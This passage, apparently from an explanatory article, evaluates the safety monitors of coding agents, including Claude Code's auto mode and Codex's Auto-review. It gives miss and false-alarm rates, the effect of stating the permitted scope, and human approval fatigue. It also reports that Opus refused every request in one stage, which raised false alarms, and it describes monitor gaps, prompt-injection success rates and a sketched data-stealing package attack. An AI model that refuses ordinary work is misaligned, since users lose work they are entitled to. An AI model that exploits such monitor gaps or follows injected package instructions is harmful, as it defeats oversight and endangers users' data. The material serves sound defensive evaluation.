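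Of the 143 unsafe actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a certain user and project. They had the monitors judge the recorded actions again, with and without this sentence:

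| Monitor | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Safe actions flagged, original request | Safe actions flagged, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence raised the implied d′ from about zero or below to between 2.5 and 3.5. Both error rates fell for every monitor, which moving a threshold can't achieve. However, the fall in Codex's false alarms could be due to chance.

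Claude Code's miss rate for the original requests is higher in this table than in the first run because its monitor doesn't always make the same decision about the same action. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unsafe actions in three rounds. With so few actions, an operator could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a new wording.

With a stronger model, the Codex and Qwen Code monitors missed about as many unsafe actions as before. The Claude Code monitor's misses fell from 10 to 1 when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5, but only because Opus refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorized actions.

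Yang and colleagues tested nine models in a common set-up. Stating in the request what was allowed cut the overall miss rate from 58% to 9%, and then adding tool outputs cut it to 2%. Without that statement, more facts about the target didn't reduce misses overall. Tool outputs can supply facts that the command lacks. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job, but the output of an earlier listing might.

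Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how much damage the action could do, and its remaining misses came partly from how it combined the two ratings. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of the 30 unsafe actions it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

Yang and colleagues took the scope sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were always complete and correct, whereas real users would have to write their own. Stating the scope also helped the agents themselves. When all three repeated the tasks with these sentences, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

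### Comparing the monitor with people

A monitor with a high miss rate may still be an improvement if users approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To find out how many dangerous commands users approve, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

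The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers also grew less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is evidence from real people of the kind of fatigue that Turan had to assume in a simulation.

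Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms came with its better detection. A monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so engineers checking commands on a live system might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

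Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

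### What a company's tests of its own product can show

Anthropic can see real incidents and traffic that outsiders can't, and in March it published an unflattering 17% miss rate. But it also chose the comparisons in its August study, which it published to support making auto mode the default. Such a study is good evidence that the monitor can catch the kinds of action tested, but weaker evidence about other actions or about whether the monitor suits a particular operator.

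Outside testers reduce some of these problems. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the monitor. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

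That is good evidence that the improvement carried over to new attacks. The fall in the overall miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is less informative because it also includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the changes. Anthropic again gives no false-alarm rate. The main change gave the monitor more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, so it may have become better at telling attacks from legitimate work, but it may also have become stricter.

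Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. The test is more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.8% rate may be out of date.

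The programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the results. He suggested a harder case, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch model files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data.
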